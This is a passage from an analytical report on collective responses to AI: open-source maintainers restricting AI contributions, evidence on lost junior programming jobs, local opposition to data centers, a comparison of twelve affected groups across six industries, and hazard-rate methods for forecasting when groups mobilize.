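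Maintainers disagree about whether the problem is getting worse. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program, estimates that 80 percent of the requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that these requests have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Better models or the new limits on contributors could explain the fall since May 2026 in Vanderose's data.

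Projects have also defended their websites against the crawlers that collect training data. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said in 2024 that blocking AI crawlers had cut its traffic by 75 percent. Anubis, a free tool released in 2025, makes each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before a page loads. One puzzle takes very little computing, but a crawler that has to solve millions of them needs a lot.

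These measures are adaptation, like publishers' blocking of crawlers. But in October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a large discussion forum, banned AI projects for everyone who posts there. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that the new rules also shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English.

### What has happened to programmers' jobs

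The best evidence of lost work concerns young programmers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed payroll records covering millions of American workers. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. The same pattern appeared in other occupations where AI can do much of the work, and it remained after the researchers controlled for shocks that affected whole firms.

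*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) examined 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer junior workers, not because they laid off more.

AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and a tax change that year made American software development more expensive. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys to official records in Denmark and found almost no effect on the pay or hours of workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development. Its data end in 2024, before AI systems could complete long programming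 tasks.

Layoffs are harder to interpret because employers choose which reasons to give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts across all occupations in 2025, or under 5 percent. In February 2026 the payments company Block said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI. Such explanations may please investors more than admitting that the company had hired too many people.

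### Why most programmers stayed quiet

Programmers like the tools more than most affected groups do. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 percent of developers used or planned to use AI tools, and 64 percent did not see AI as a threat to their jobs. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the opposite among the artists they surveyed. Neither sample is representative, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference. Developers' lack of organized resistance doesn't mean they are satisfied, since more of those surveyed distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it.

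Few programmers sue because their legal claims are weak, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling has made those claims weaker. Weak claims can't explain the lack of strikes and petitions, which don't depend on copyright.

High pay and easy exit are a less convincing explanation, because technology workers protested most when they could change jobs most easily. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that researchers have paid little attention to activism by AI engineers, probably because skilled and mobile workers seem to have little reason to resist. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts how Google's work on Project Maven, a US military AI program, became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out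 over sexual harassment. Scarce skills made it safer to speak up, so programmers could become less likely to do so in a weaker job market.

Abdalla's (2025) study of worker activism, *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, is consistent with that. Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for political action by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153 cases. The cases peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, which Abdalla suggests may be due to harsher treatment of protesters or less press coverage. Leaks made up 22 percent, internal protests such as petitions another 22 percent, and lawsuits 16 percent. Many of the cases were individual acts, so the total overstates mobilization.

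| Cause of action | Share of 153 cases |
|---|---|
| Working conditions, including pay and employment status | 28% |
| Diversity and discrimination | 16% |
| Palestine and opposition to war | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 10% |

Abdalla does not name AI replacing workers as one of the main causes, although some such disputes could fall under working conditions. The data also end before most of the evidence on junior hiring appeared. These workers do act together over moral questions in the data, so a dislike of politics does not fully explain their silence about jobs.

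Few programmers have a union to raise the issue for them. According to *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), the Communications Workers of America began its campaign to organize technology workers only in January 2020. Unlike actors, programmers without a union contract have no expiry date that forces their employer to discuss AI. Among the exceptions are game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft company, who won AI protections through their union in 2023.

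The hiring data point to another explanation, one that best fits the loss of junior jobs. Suppose a company that used to hire 25 junior programmers a year hires only 10, and 3,000 people apply. Nobody loses a job. Each applicant's chance of being hired falls from 0.83 percent to 0.33 percent, an expected loss of $500 at a salary of $100,000. The 15 people who would have been hired lose far more, but nobody, including them, can tell who they are. They receive the same rejection as the other 2,975 and have no reason to blame AI. A union at the company would represent its current staff, who may benefit from the tools.

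This is Olson's problem in an extreme form, because the people who lose the most can't identify themselves, let alone find one another. Universities and student societies are the most likely to speak for them, since they see whole classes of graduates fail to find work. Lamb's decision to spend less time on newcomers also harms some of these people, because newcomers have traditionally learned and shown their skills by contributing to open-source projects.

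### Signs that the quiet is ending

Some employees have begun to object. In November 2025, a month after Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts, more than 1,000 of its employees anonymously signed a letter warning that the company's rush into AI threatened jobs, democracy and the climate. In July 2025, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, and unions protested within weeks. The company's chief executive denied that AI was the reason for the cuts.

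Both protests followed layoffs, even though researchers have found most of the damage in hiring. People laid off together know they were affected, know one another and know which company to blame. Programmers will be much more likely to mobilize if employers go from hiring fewer juniors to dismissing experienced staff and openly cite AI as the reason. Block's announcement was the kind of event that could trigger this. So far, though, the clearest change in 2026 has been among volunteer maintainers, who are restricting contributions to protect their time, and most of their policies still allow code written with AI.

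## Neighbors of data centers

Unlike the junior programmers who lose most from AI, people who live next to a proposed data center, a warehouse of computers that trains or runs AI models, can tell that they are affected. They have no copyright claim, and most had no organization when the project was proposed. Yet in the first three months of 2026, local opponents helped block or delay at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Based on the closest earlier research, many forecasters would have expected most of these places to stay quiet.

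### Twenty communities, counted twice

To learn how often threatened communities fight back, the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed major energy projects. The Environmental Protection Agency had judged that each project posed significant environmental risks, so federal law required a formal review. McAdam and Boudet chose communities based on that judgment rather than starting from famous protests, so a community was included whatever its residents did next. *Comparing Communities “At Risk” for Mobilization* (2012), a chapter of their book, contrasts the usual alternatives of statistical studies of many cases, which lack detail, and studies of a single movement, which can't show how typical it is.

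McAdam counts one movement among the 20 communities and describes it as short-lived and tame. That community held 24 of the 28 protests, and none of the 28 led to an arrest, an injury or property damage. Almost a third of the communities came to welcome their projects as a source of jobs.

Wright and Boudet, in *To Act or Not to Act*, studied the same 20 communities and found movements in ten. The base rate is therefore 5 or 50 percent, depending on what counts as a movement. The four protests outside McAdam's one community took place in at most four other communities, so at least five of Wright and Boudet's ten movements probably held no protests. They presumably relied on quieter methods, such as petitions and public comments. Even with an agreed definition, 20 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent for one in 20, and from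 about 27 to 73 percent for ten in 20.

A police chief who wants to know whether to expect crowds should use the lower figure, and a developer who wants to know whether anyone will contest a permit should use the higher one. The higher figure is also closer to the standard for mobilization used for musicians and publishers, which counts organized lobbying.

Wright and Boudet also found that local circumstances, rather than objective measures of danger, explained who wanted to fight. These circumstances included whether the community was short of money or already lived with similar industry. Motivated residents also needed the means to act, such as resources and receptive officials.

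### What the main tracker counts

Most national figures on data center opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The project describes its research as nonpartisan. It sells its detailed reports, so outsiders can't easily check the recent project lists.

Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, describes how researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They call a project blocked if officials reject it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. They call it delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has set back its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Opposition groups include those fighting related power plants and transmission lines.

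| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The 2025 figures come from *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) and Fortune (2026). The 2026 figures come from *Q1 2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion of halted investment for the third quarter of 2026.

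The number of opposition groups grew even faster. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, reports that Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in 49 states three months later. Data Center Watch's first report found 142 groups but covered only 28 states, so some of the growth since then may come from a wider search.

A few very large projects dominate the dollar totals. In the first report, two projects made up $38.7 billion of the $64 billion. One was a $14 billion plan in Arizona that the developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. The other, a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia, had already been rezoned but faced lawsuits. Another Virginia project was still listed as delayed after county officials had approved it, partly because opponents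 might still fight its power lines.

Opposition is also rarely the only cause of a delay, as Data Center Watch acknowledges. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late. Natelli Investments blamed changes to zoning rules when it dropped a project in Wake County, North Carolina, but it had also faced months of protests and petitions.

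### The projects that nobody fought

Data Center Watch doesn't list places without opposition, so the best available count of all planned projects comes from Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro counted 770 planned projects and that residents or activists were contesting at least 99 of them. As many as 671 projects, or 87 percent, therefore had no recorded opposition. Some of those were probably not yet public, and Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* had earlier called its own count of contested projects a likely underestimate.

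The choice of denominator changes the rate at least as much as the choice of definition did in the 20 communities.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or delayed, among projects already facing organized protest (April–June 2025) | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| Contested, among all planned projects (Heatmap Pro) | 99 of 770 | 13% |
| Canceled in 2025 over local opposition, compared with planned projects | 25 to 770 | 3% |
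| Blocked or delayed in early 2026, compared with projects due to start construction in 2026–2030 | 75 to 3,146 | 2% |

The first row comes from *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter*. The 3,146 projects in the last row come from Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. The last two rows are only rough ratios because they combine different lists or periods.

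The 67 percent figure that news stories often quote measures how often opponents disrupt a project once they have organized. The second row is the relevant one for predicting whether they will organize at all. Heatmap's data also suggest that about 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition end in cancellation. If all 99 contested projects met sustained opposition, about 40 would eventually be cancelled, or 5 percent of all planned projects.

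Counts of cancellations vary too. Heatmap Pro found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, while the research firm Sightline listed only nine in February 2026, according to Axios.

### Statehouses and ballots

Lawmakers filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria, or temporary bans, in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one, according to Data Center Watch, and Oklahoma's bill also failed. New York adopted a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, the first statewide moratorium. A bill is therefore good evidence that a group is lobbying but weak evidence that it will get a law.

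By January 2026, more than 60 towns and counties had passed a moratorium on data centers or an ordinance restricting them, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*.

Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* counted 17 ballot measures on data centers that had advanced so far in 2026 and ten that had not. Some would require developers to win a public vote before building, and others would cap noise, restrict power and water use, change zoning rules or attach financial guarantees to tax breaks. Voters have also stopped a project by removing officials. In June 2023, residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month, according to Data Center Watch.

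A local vote against a data center doesn't always stop construction. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that work on it began weeks later.

### Why opposition spread

Rising electricity bills gave people who lived miles from any site a reason to object. In a Politico poll cited in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), support for a new local data center fell by half if it would add $10 to monthly bills. Heatmap finds that places with rising bills are more likely to restrict data centers, though the industry denies being the only cause of the increases. Aurora, Illinois, paused data center development for 180 days after residents complained about bills and other problems. Opponents mentioned water more often than power, in over 40 percent of the contested projects.

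Olson's theory would predict little action over a loss of ten dollars a month spread across many households. But a few neighbors also expect large losses from noise or falling house prices. Suppose 40 households beside a site each expect to lose $30,000, while 5,000 others expect to pay $120 a year more for power. Any one of the 40 has good reason to spend a month knocking on doors. The other 5,000 can help by attending an evening meeting, which is much easier than joining a lawsuit.

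Developers often need a zoning change or permit from a local board, and residents can speak at a public hearing before the board votes. The hearing gives neighbors a date to organize around, as a contract's expiry does for actors, and forecasters can find that date on a public agenda. In Howell, Michigan, so many people came to oppose a data center that officials held the hearing in a high school gymnasium. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a proposal minutes before the council was reportedly going to reject it. Uptime Institute notes that cancellations typically come during land purchase, zoning and planning, before construction.

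Local control is a more likely explanation for the surge than hearings alone, because the 20 energy projects also went through public review. Federal law required those reviews, whereas local officials decide most data center permits and face the same residents at the next election. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. The mayor of Matthews, North Carolina, told Levy that messages about one proposal ran "999 to one against". The project would have paid for half the city's budget, but the developers withdrew it from the agenda after the mayor warned them they would lose.

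Secrecy made some hearings angrier. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state and local officials had known about a huge data center for a year before residents did. A records request by the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy brought out documents describing its scale days before an October 2025 rezoning vote. Residents found one another on social media, and one ordered 100 yard signs. The released emails showed who had known and when, which made them ideal evidence for residents at Felstiner and colleagues' "blaming" stage.

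Residents of one town learn from residents of another. Virginia, which has the longest experience with data centers, had a statewide coalition by 2023 and 42 opposition groups by early 2025. Groups in Indiana and Georgia now share strategies. Each visible success may also persuade more people to join. In June 2026, Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium because Google had proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown.

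Some places restrict data centers before anyone proposes one there. Harpersville, Alabama, paused them for six months after developers approached nearby towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned them through 2031 with no specific project proposed. Rogelberg quotes Data Center Watch's finding that in some cases a "mere rumor" was enough to start organized resistance. In these places, a lag measured from a project's announcement would be negative.

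National organizations then joined in, with Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights group NAACP backing a coalition of 500 groups. Other groups redirected existing campaigns, much as McAdam would predict. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group that had long worked on electricity rates, began fighting data centers when it saw how much power they would need. Experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence for the claim, made by some of the industry's supporters, that Chinese money is behind the national groups.

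Not everyone in an affected town opposes a data center. A landowner who sells the site gains, as does a school district that expects new tax revenue. The district in the Indianapolis case supported Google's project. Construction workers may want the jobs. The split resembles the one between record labels and session players, because those who can sell something to the developer often want the deployment to go ahead.

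Most groups begin by lobbying through petitions, letters and hearings. If they sue, they usually do so later, claiming that officials didn't follow their own rules. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, expects more of these fights to move into court.

### Would the older study have missed the surge?

McAdam's 5 percent rate predicts about 39 contested projects among Heatmap Pro's 770 planned ones, and Wright and Boudet's 50 percent, which uses a broader definition, predicts 385. The recorded number was at least 99, so McAdam's rate was too low and the broader one was too high, at least in 2025. Part of the surge came from growth in the number of proposals, which would have led to many more fights even if the same share of towns had resisted as before.

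The study's explanation of why places differ would have been more useful than either rate. Almost a third of the 20 communities had welcomed their projects for the jobs, but people often complain that data centers bring few jobs. Developers were also moving into rural areas with little experience of such facilities, and Wright and Boudet's findings suggest that resistance is stronger in such places. A forecaster who checked those conditions in 2024 could have raised the estimate well above McAdam's 5 percent.

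The study was much less suited to predicting how fast opposition would spread. It compared 20 places, each facing its own project, and did not estimate the rate at which opposition in one town leads to opposition in another. It also counted communities as at risk only if they had a proposal, so it would have left out Harpersville and Independence County. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist who studies disputes over unpopular facilities, says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers who meet organized resistance relocate instead of giving up. One town's victory can therefore put another town at risk.

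But extending the trend would also have failed. At the growth rate of the first quarter of 2026, there would be more than 7,700 opposition groups by the end of the year. The number of blocked or delayed projects fell by 40 percent in the next quarter, although that is a count of projects, not groups.

At least three organizations correctly predicted that opposition to data centers would grow. In late 2024 Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, warned that local opposition would probably increase, citing data centers' growing use of energy and water and their rising carbon emissions. The other two made their predictions in 2025, based on similar fights that had already begun. Data Center Watch predicted that other states would follow Virginia. Heatmap compared data centers with wind and solar farms, which had faced local bans for a decade, and thought the hostility to data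 centers could become much larger. None of the three said how many towns would act or by when, so their forecasts would have looked just as accurate if opposition had grown half as fast.

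## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Data Center Watch and Heatmap foresaw the data center backlash by comparing it with earlier fights, and the table below likewise compares all six cases. Each row describes a subgroup just before its first public act, based on the member that acted first: The New York Times for publishers that sued, the Associated Press for those that licensed, film and television actors for the union, and Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage for non-union actors. Getty and Shutterstock have separate rows because they responded differently. For subgroups of individuals, an act counts only if someone took it on behalf of others, which excludes a stock photographer's solo lawsuit against LAION. "Expected" means that members feared a loss but had little proof of one yet.

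| Subgroup | Visible loss | Enforceable right | Standing organization | Paying market for a license | Trigger | First action | Lag in months, from release / from trigger | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Expected | Copyright | RIAA | A few buyers | None with a clear date | Suit, June 2024 | 6 / none | Sue, then license |
| Session players | Unshared license money | Contract clause | Musicians' union | Only for the labels | First label license | Suit, June 2026 | 30 / 7 | Sue |
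| Publishers that sued | Copied articles | Copyright | The company | Yes | Failed talks | Suit, December 2023 | 13 / unknown | Sue |
| Publishers that licensed | Expected | Copyright | The company | Yes | None with a clear date | License, July 2023 | None | License |
| Getty | Its watermark in outputs | Copyright | The company | Yes | None with a clear date | Suit, January 2023 | 5 / none | Sue |
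| Shutterstock | Expected | Rarely | The company | Yes | None with a clear date | Dataset sales, July 2021 | None | License |
| Stock contributors | Hard to see | Copyright, limited by terms | None | Only through the agency | Search tool, September 2022 | None | None | No visible action |
| Illustrators | Their names used as prompts | Weak, often unregistered | Small | No | Search tool, September 2022 | Protest, December 2022 | 4 / 3 | Lobby, then sue |
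| Union actors | Expected | None covering AI | SAG-AFTRA | Little | Contract expiry | Strike, July 2023 | 6 / under 1 | Strike |
| Non-union actors | Their own voices on sale | Publicity law, written promises | None | Little | Hearing the clone | Suit, May 2024 | 16 / 10 | Sue |
| Programmers | Uncredited code | Weak, license terms | Small | No | Copilot's wider release | Boycott call, June 2022 | 12 / 0 | Lobby, then sue |
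| Data center neighbors | Expected | None | Rarely | Only for landowners | Public hearing | Petitions, hearings | Varies | Lobby |

Nine of the 12 subgroups mobilized, but that isn't a base rate, because only the data center case included a list of the whole at-risk population.

### Same technology, different response

Suno's software threatened the labels and the session players through the same recordings, and both had an organization with lawyers. The labels sued after six months and the musicians' union after 30. RIAA's *Record Companies Bring Landmark Cases for Responsible AI Against Suno and Udio* (2024), which announced the labels' suits, included statements of support from 11 other organizations. Among them were SAG-AFTRA and the musicians' union, whose president, Tino Gagliardi, wrote, "We support the RIAA in this lawsuit." Less than two years later, the union sued two of the three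 labels it had supported.

The difference in rights explains most of this. The players' claim rested on their contract's new-use clause, and a forecaster who knew that clause in 2024 could have named the likely defendant and the event to wait for. Rights don't fully explain the case, because the union was also negotiating a new contract with the labels, and Universal complained that the union had sued in the middle of those talks.

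Getty had both the rights and the money to enforce them, whereas at Shutterstock the contributors held most of the claims and the company had the means to pursue them. No collective suit followed at Shutterstock. The company might not have sued even with full rights, since it was already earning money from developers.

Union members did not consistently mobilize faster than people without a union. Film actors struck six months after ElevenLabs opened to the public. Game performers in the same union struck after 18 months, while Lehrman and Sage, who had no union, sued after 16. The union mattered more for the result. Its contracts cover everyone who works under them, whereas Lovo's bankruptcy has stalled Lehrman and Sage's suit. Audiobook narrators allow a closer comparison because they all do the same job. Those who had SAG-AFTRA's help in the Findaway Voices dispute got what they wanted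 within weeks, though they also had a specific contract clause to object to. Those who sued ElevenLabs did so 19 months after it opened and settled the following year.

The news publishers that sued and those that licensed are the hardest pair to separate, because their entries for rights, organization and market are nearly identical. They differed in the price offered and whether the publisher accepted it, which outsiders rarely see. The developer's choices also matter. In Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who advises publishers, observes that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. OpenAI has signed many in the United States, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, most publishers there never receive an offer.

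### Scoring the theories

Each theory of mobilization implies a yes-or-no prediction for every row. A theory scores a point if it predicts mobilization and the subgroup mobilized, or if it predicts none and the subgroup only licensed or did nothing.

| Theory | Predicts mobilization when | Score out of 12 | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | One member's stake exceeds the cost of acting, or union dues cover it | 7 | Licensing publishers, Shutterstock, illustrators, non-union actors, programmers |
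| Organization | Some organization already represents the group | 8 | Licensing publishers, Shutterstock, non-union actors, neighbors |
| Opportunity | A dated event improves the odds | 7 | Labels, publishers that sued, Getty, contributors, programmers |
| Grievance and identity | Members know of the harm and blame the deployer | 10 | Licensing publishers, programmers |
| Legal capacity | One party has a strong claim and can pay for a test case | 6 | Licensing publishers, illustrators, union actors, non-union actors, programmers, neighbors |
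| Thresholds | Someone is willing to go first | Not scored | |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because predicting that every subgroup would mobilize would score 9, higher than every theory except grievance. The scoring also unfairly favors grievance. People who sue or strike explain publicly why they feel wronged, so much of the evidence for coding a group as aggrieved comes from the action the theory is supposed to predict. Where researchers asked people about their feelings separately, as Jiang and colleagues did with visual artists, nearly everyone disliked generative AI, but few had sued.

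Thresholds can't be scored because nobody measured them beforehand. Granovetter's threshold model may still describe how data center opposition spread from town to town and explain why more newspapers sued OpenAI after others had.

Four of the five scored theories are wrong about the publishers that license their work. They explain who has the motive or the means to fight, but a firm that can fight credibly can also charge a good price for not fighting. Hirschman's idea of exit fits these publishers and Shutterstock better. It is a poorer fit for the Times, which sued only after license talks had failed.

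Opportunity theory does not easily explain why some visual artists organized and others did not. The Have I Been Trained search tool improved the chances of success as much for stock contributors as for illustrators, but only the illustrators, who had public followings and willing lawyers, organized.

Legal capacity has the lowest score but is the best guide to the form mobilization takes. The four mobilized subgroups with a strong claim and the money to pursue it (the labels, the session players, the publishers that sued and Getty) all began with a lawsuit. Of the other five, only the non-union actors did. If five of the nine subgroups had been picked at random to begin with a lawsuit, all four of those with a strong claim and money would have been picked about 4 percent of the time. That figure doesn't account for the other patterns one could have looked for in the same table.

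### Two simple rules

Having both a standing organization and an enforceable right does not reliably predict early action, though the music industry suggests that it would. Five subgroups clearly had both: labels, session players, both kinds of publisher and Getty. Two of the five acted within 12 months of release. Four of the other seven also acted early, if one includes data center neighbors, who usually act before officials vote. The result reverses under a looser coding that also credits the illustrators and programmers, who had small organizations and weak claims. Four of the seven subgroups with both conditions then acted early, against two of the five without them.

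The lag varied widely among other groups from the same cases, even when both conditions held. Music publishers sued Anthropic after seven months, GEMA sued Suno after 13, and the first Alden newspapers sued OpenAI after 17. DPCMO, the Danish publishers' joint body, took 39 months, although it had existed since 2021 and represented almost the entire Danish news industry. Its purpose was to sell licenses, and it tried negotiation and mediation before going to court. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that it would still prefer commercial deals. GEMA also offered a license first, whereas the RIAA was used to suing. A forecaster should therefore check what an organization normally does as well as whether it exists.

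The second rule is that a paying market leads to a license, often after a suit. All five subgroups that could sell licenses themselves have done so: the labels, both kinds of publisher, Getty and Shutterstock. The other seven have not, apart from individual deals and a few voice agreements. The rule is partly circular, since the best evidence of a market is that someone has already sold in it.

The cases give less support to the claim that licensing often follows a suit. Among these cases, only the record labels licensed to a developer they had sued, and Sony still hasn't. The Times licensed its journalism to Amazon while still suing OpenAI, and Getty was selling licenses before it sued Stability. The Brazilian newspaper Folha also licensed to a developer it had sued, but it isn't a typical publisher.

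The rule works better when applied to one developer at a time. USA Today Co., then called Gannett, agreed to supply Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, joined Perplexity's publisher program in July 2025 and licensed to Meta that December. When it signed with Perplexity, the company invited other interested AI companies to get in touch (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*). In October 2026 it sued OpenAI. Reach, a large British newspaper group, has signed with Amazon and Google and was considering legal action against OpenAI earlier this year. For both companies, a forecaster would have done well to list the developers already paying and treat the rest as possible defendants.

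AI companies that license other people's work may not want yours. The British parenting forum Mumsnet offered OpenAI a license, but its founder, Justine Roberts, says it was told that OpenAI was more interested in data that is hard to get online. Mumsnet began legal action in July 2024. Demand can also change. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) interviews Rob Kelly, who has logged those deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them. That is bad for anyone whose main asset is an archive, as Shutterstock's falling data revenue suggests.

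### What explains the timing

The size of a group's loss does little to explain when it mobilizes. News publishers all faced ChatGPT, but the Times sued 13 months after its release and USA Today Co., which has more than 200 local news brands and is seeking $250 million, sued after 47 months. A few illustrators sued Midjourney 29 months before Disney and Universal did. Young software developers may have suffered the largest measured loss in any of the cases but haven't organized, while the prospect of slightly higher electricity bills has turned many people against data centers.

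Triggers predict when groups mobilize better than release dates do. Seven groups have both a release date and a dated trigger. Five are in the table. The other two are the game performers, who struck 18 months after ElevenLabs opened and 20 months after their contract expired, and the MediaNews papers, which sued 36 months after ChatGPT's release and days before the three-year limit might have expired. The median lag for the seven groups is 16 months from the product's release and three months from the trigger.

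Part of that improvement is automatic, because most triggers happen after the release and counting from a later date shortens the lag. Counting from a random date between the release and the first act would cut the median lag to about eight months. Counting from the triggers cuts it to three, which is still better, but the person who chose them already knew when each group had acted.

The musicians' union's suit shows how easy it is to find a trigger in hindsight. The union sued seven months after the first label license, during contract talks, and two days after Suno announced its $400 million funding round, as Music Business Worldwide noted. The labels' own suit came about a month after an earlier Suno funding round, of $125 million, according to *All 3 Major Labels Are Suing AI Start-ups for Copyright Infringement*. The money could have mattered to the labels because it made Suno worth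 suing. The union wasn't suing Suno, so the timing of its suit was probably a coincidence, but someone looking only for funding rounds would have counted both as triggers.

A stricter test uses only dates known in advance. Film actors struck within a month of their contract's expiry, and the MediaNews papers sued within days of their deadline, but the game performers waited 20 months. A contract's expiry date is more useful for ruling out a strike before that date than for predicting one after it, since only three of the eight bargaining rounds led to a strike.

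Getty and the labels, two of the quickest to act, had no trigger that a forecaster could have dated in advance. They had strong claims and could pay lawyers, so they needed little beyond the product itself and time to prepare a complaint. Triggers mattered more to groups that lacked something they needed to act. The players had no claim until the labels sold licenses, and Lehrman and Sage didn't know about their clones until they heard one.

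### How far to trust twelve rows

The table has five explanatory columns. Even if each were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and 12 rows can fill at most 12 of them, so several explanations will always fit equally well. The session players, for example, acted late, and they had no copyright, no market of their own and an ally already in court, but one row can't show which of these mattered most.

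The rows are not independent either. The 12 subgroups come from six industries, and even six would be a generous estimate of the number of separate cases because the industries are linked. The same lawyers represented programmers and illustrators. SAG-AFTRA supported the labels' suits while preparing its own strike against game companies. Getty and Shutterstock spent 18 months trying to merge.

The outcome of one group's case can also change another group's choice. Press Gazette reports the view that GEMA's win over OpenAI in Munich set a precedent that would help protect journalists, although GEMA's members write songs. The *Bartz* settlement gave music companies a price for pirated copies, and programmers' defeat in *Doe v. GitHub* gave Anthropic an argument against music publishers. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese,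 2026) describes the outside briefs filed in a single case. If we compare groups as though each decides alone, we will attribute some of this influence to the group's own characteristics.

These links probably help explain why suits have become more frequent. *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024, still updated) had reached 90 American cases by March 10, 2026, and the blog's July map of the litigation showed 128. The count took more than five years to reach 90, then rose by 38 in a little over four months. The list counts cases separately even if a court later combines them, so the number of groups suing has grown more slowly. Still, a lag measured in 2023, when no rights holder had won anything, likely overstates the lag for a similar group that discovers its loss today.

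A broad ruling that training is fair use would just as quickly weaken the copyright claims of labels, publishers, agencies and illustrators, all at the same time. Such a ruling could come after June 2027 in the labels' first case against Suno. It would not change the actors' contracts or the neighbors' hearings.

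## Forecasting methods and their record

The 12 subgroups suggest what to look for, but a forecast also needs a probability and a date. Forecasters of protests, lawsuits and strikes have several methods for producing these, and some have published accuracy scores. Most of those scores are for related questions, such as how a lawsuit will end or whether a city will have a march next week.

### Base rates and the hazard formula

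A base rate doesn't say how long groups took to mobilize. A hazard rate, written λ, adds time. It is the number of first actions per month for each group that has not yet acted. If λ stays constant, the probability that a group acts within t months is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

The term exp(−λt) is the probability that the group is still quiet after t months. To stay quiet for a year, a group has to stay quiet through every short interval in that year, and multiplying the probabilities for those intervals gives the exponential.

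A forecaster estimates λ by dividing the number of first actions by the total time the groups spent at risk. Suppose ten groups face a new AI product and an analyst follows them for 24 months. Three act, after 6, 12 and 18 months, and seven stay quiet. The three contribute 36 group-months before their first actions, and the other seven contribute 168.

| | All ten groups | Only the three that acted |
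|---|---|---|
| First actions | 3 | 3 |
| Group-months at risk | 204 | 36 |
| λ per month | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Chance of acting within 12 months | 16% | 63% |
| Chance of acting within 36 months | 41% | 95% |

Leaving out groups that have not mobilized raises the forecast probability of mobilization within a year from 16 to 63 percent. Even the 16 percent estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 40 percent, because it is based on only three mobilizations.

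A constant λ is also unrealistic for groups that wait for a trigger. A forecaster can instead split the period into parts with different rates, so that P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂)). If a union's contract bars strikes for the next eight months, λ₁ is close to zero for a strike. If the rate is 0.05 a month over the four months after the contract expires, the chance of a strike within the year is about 18 percent, nearly all of it in those four months.

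The groups easiest to mobilize tend to act first, so a rate measured in a product's first year will usually overstate the chance that groups still silent in its fourth year will mobilize. However, the number of American AI suits grew much faster in 2026 than before, so an old rate may be too low for a group that can copy someone else's complaint.

### Lists that record only action

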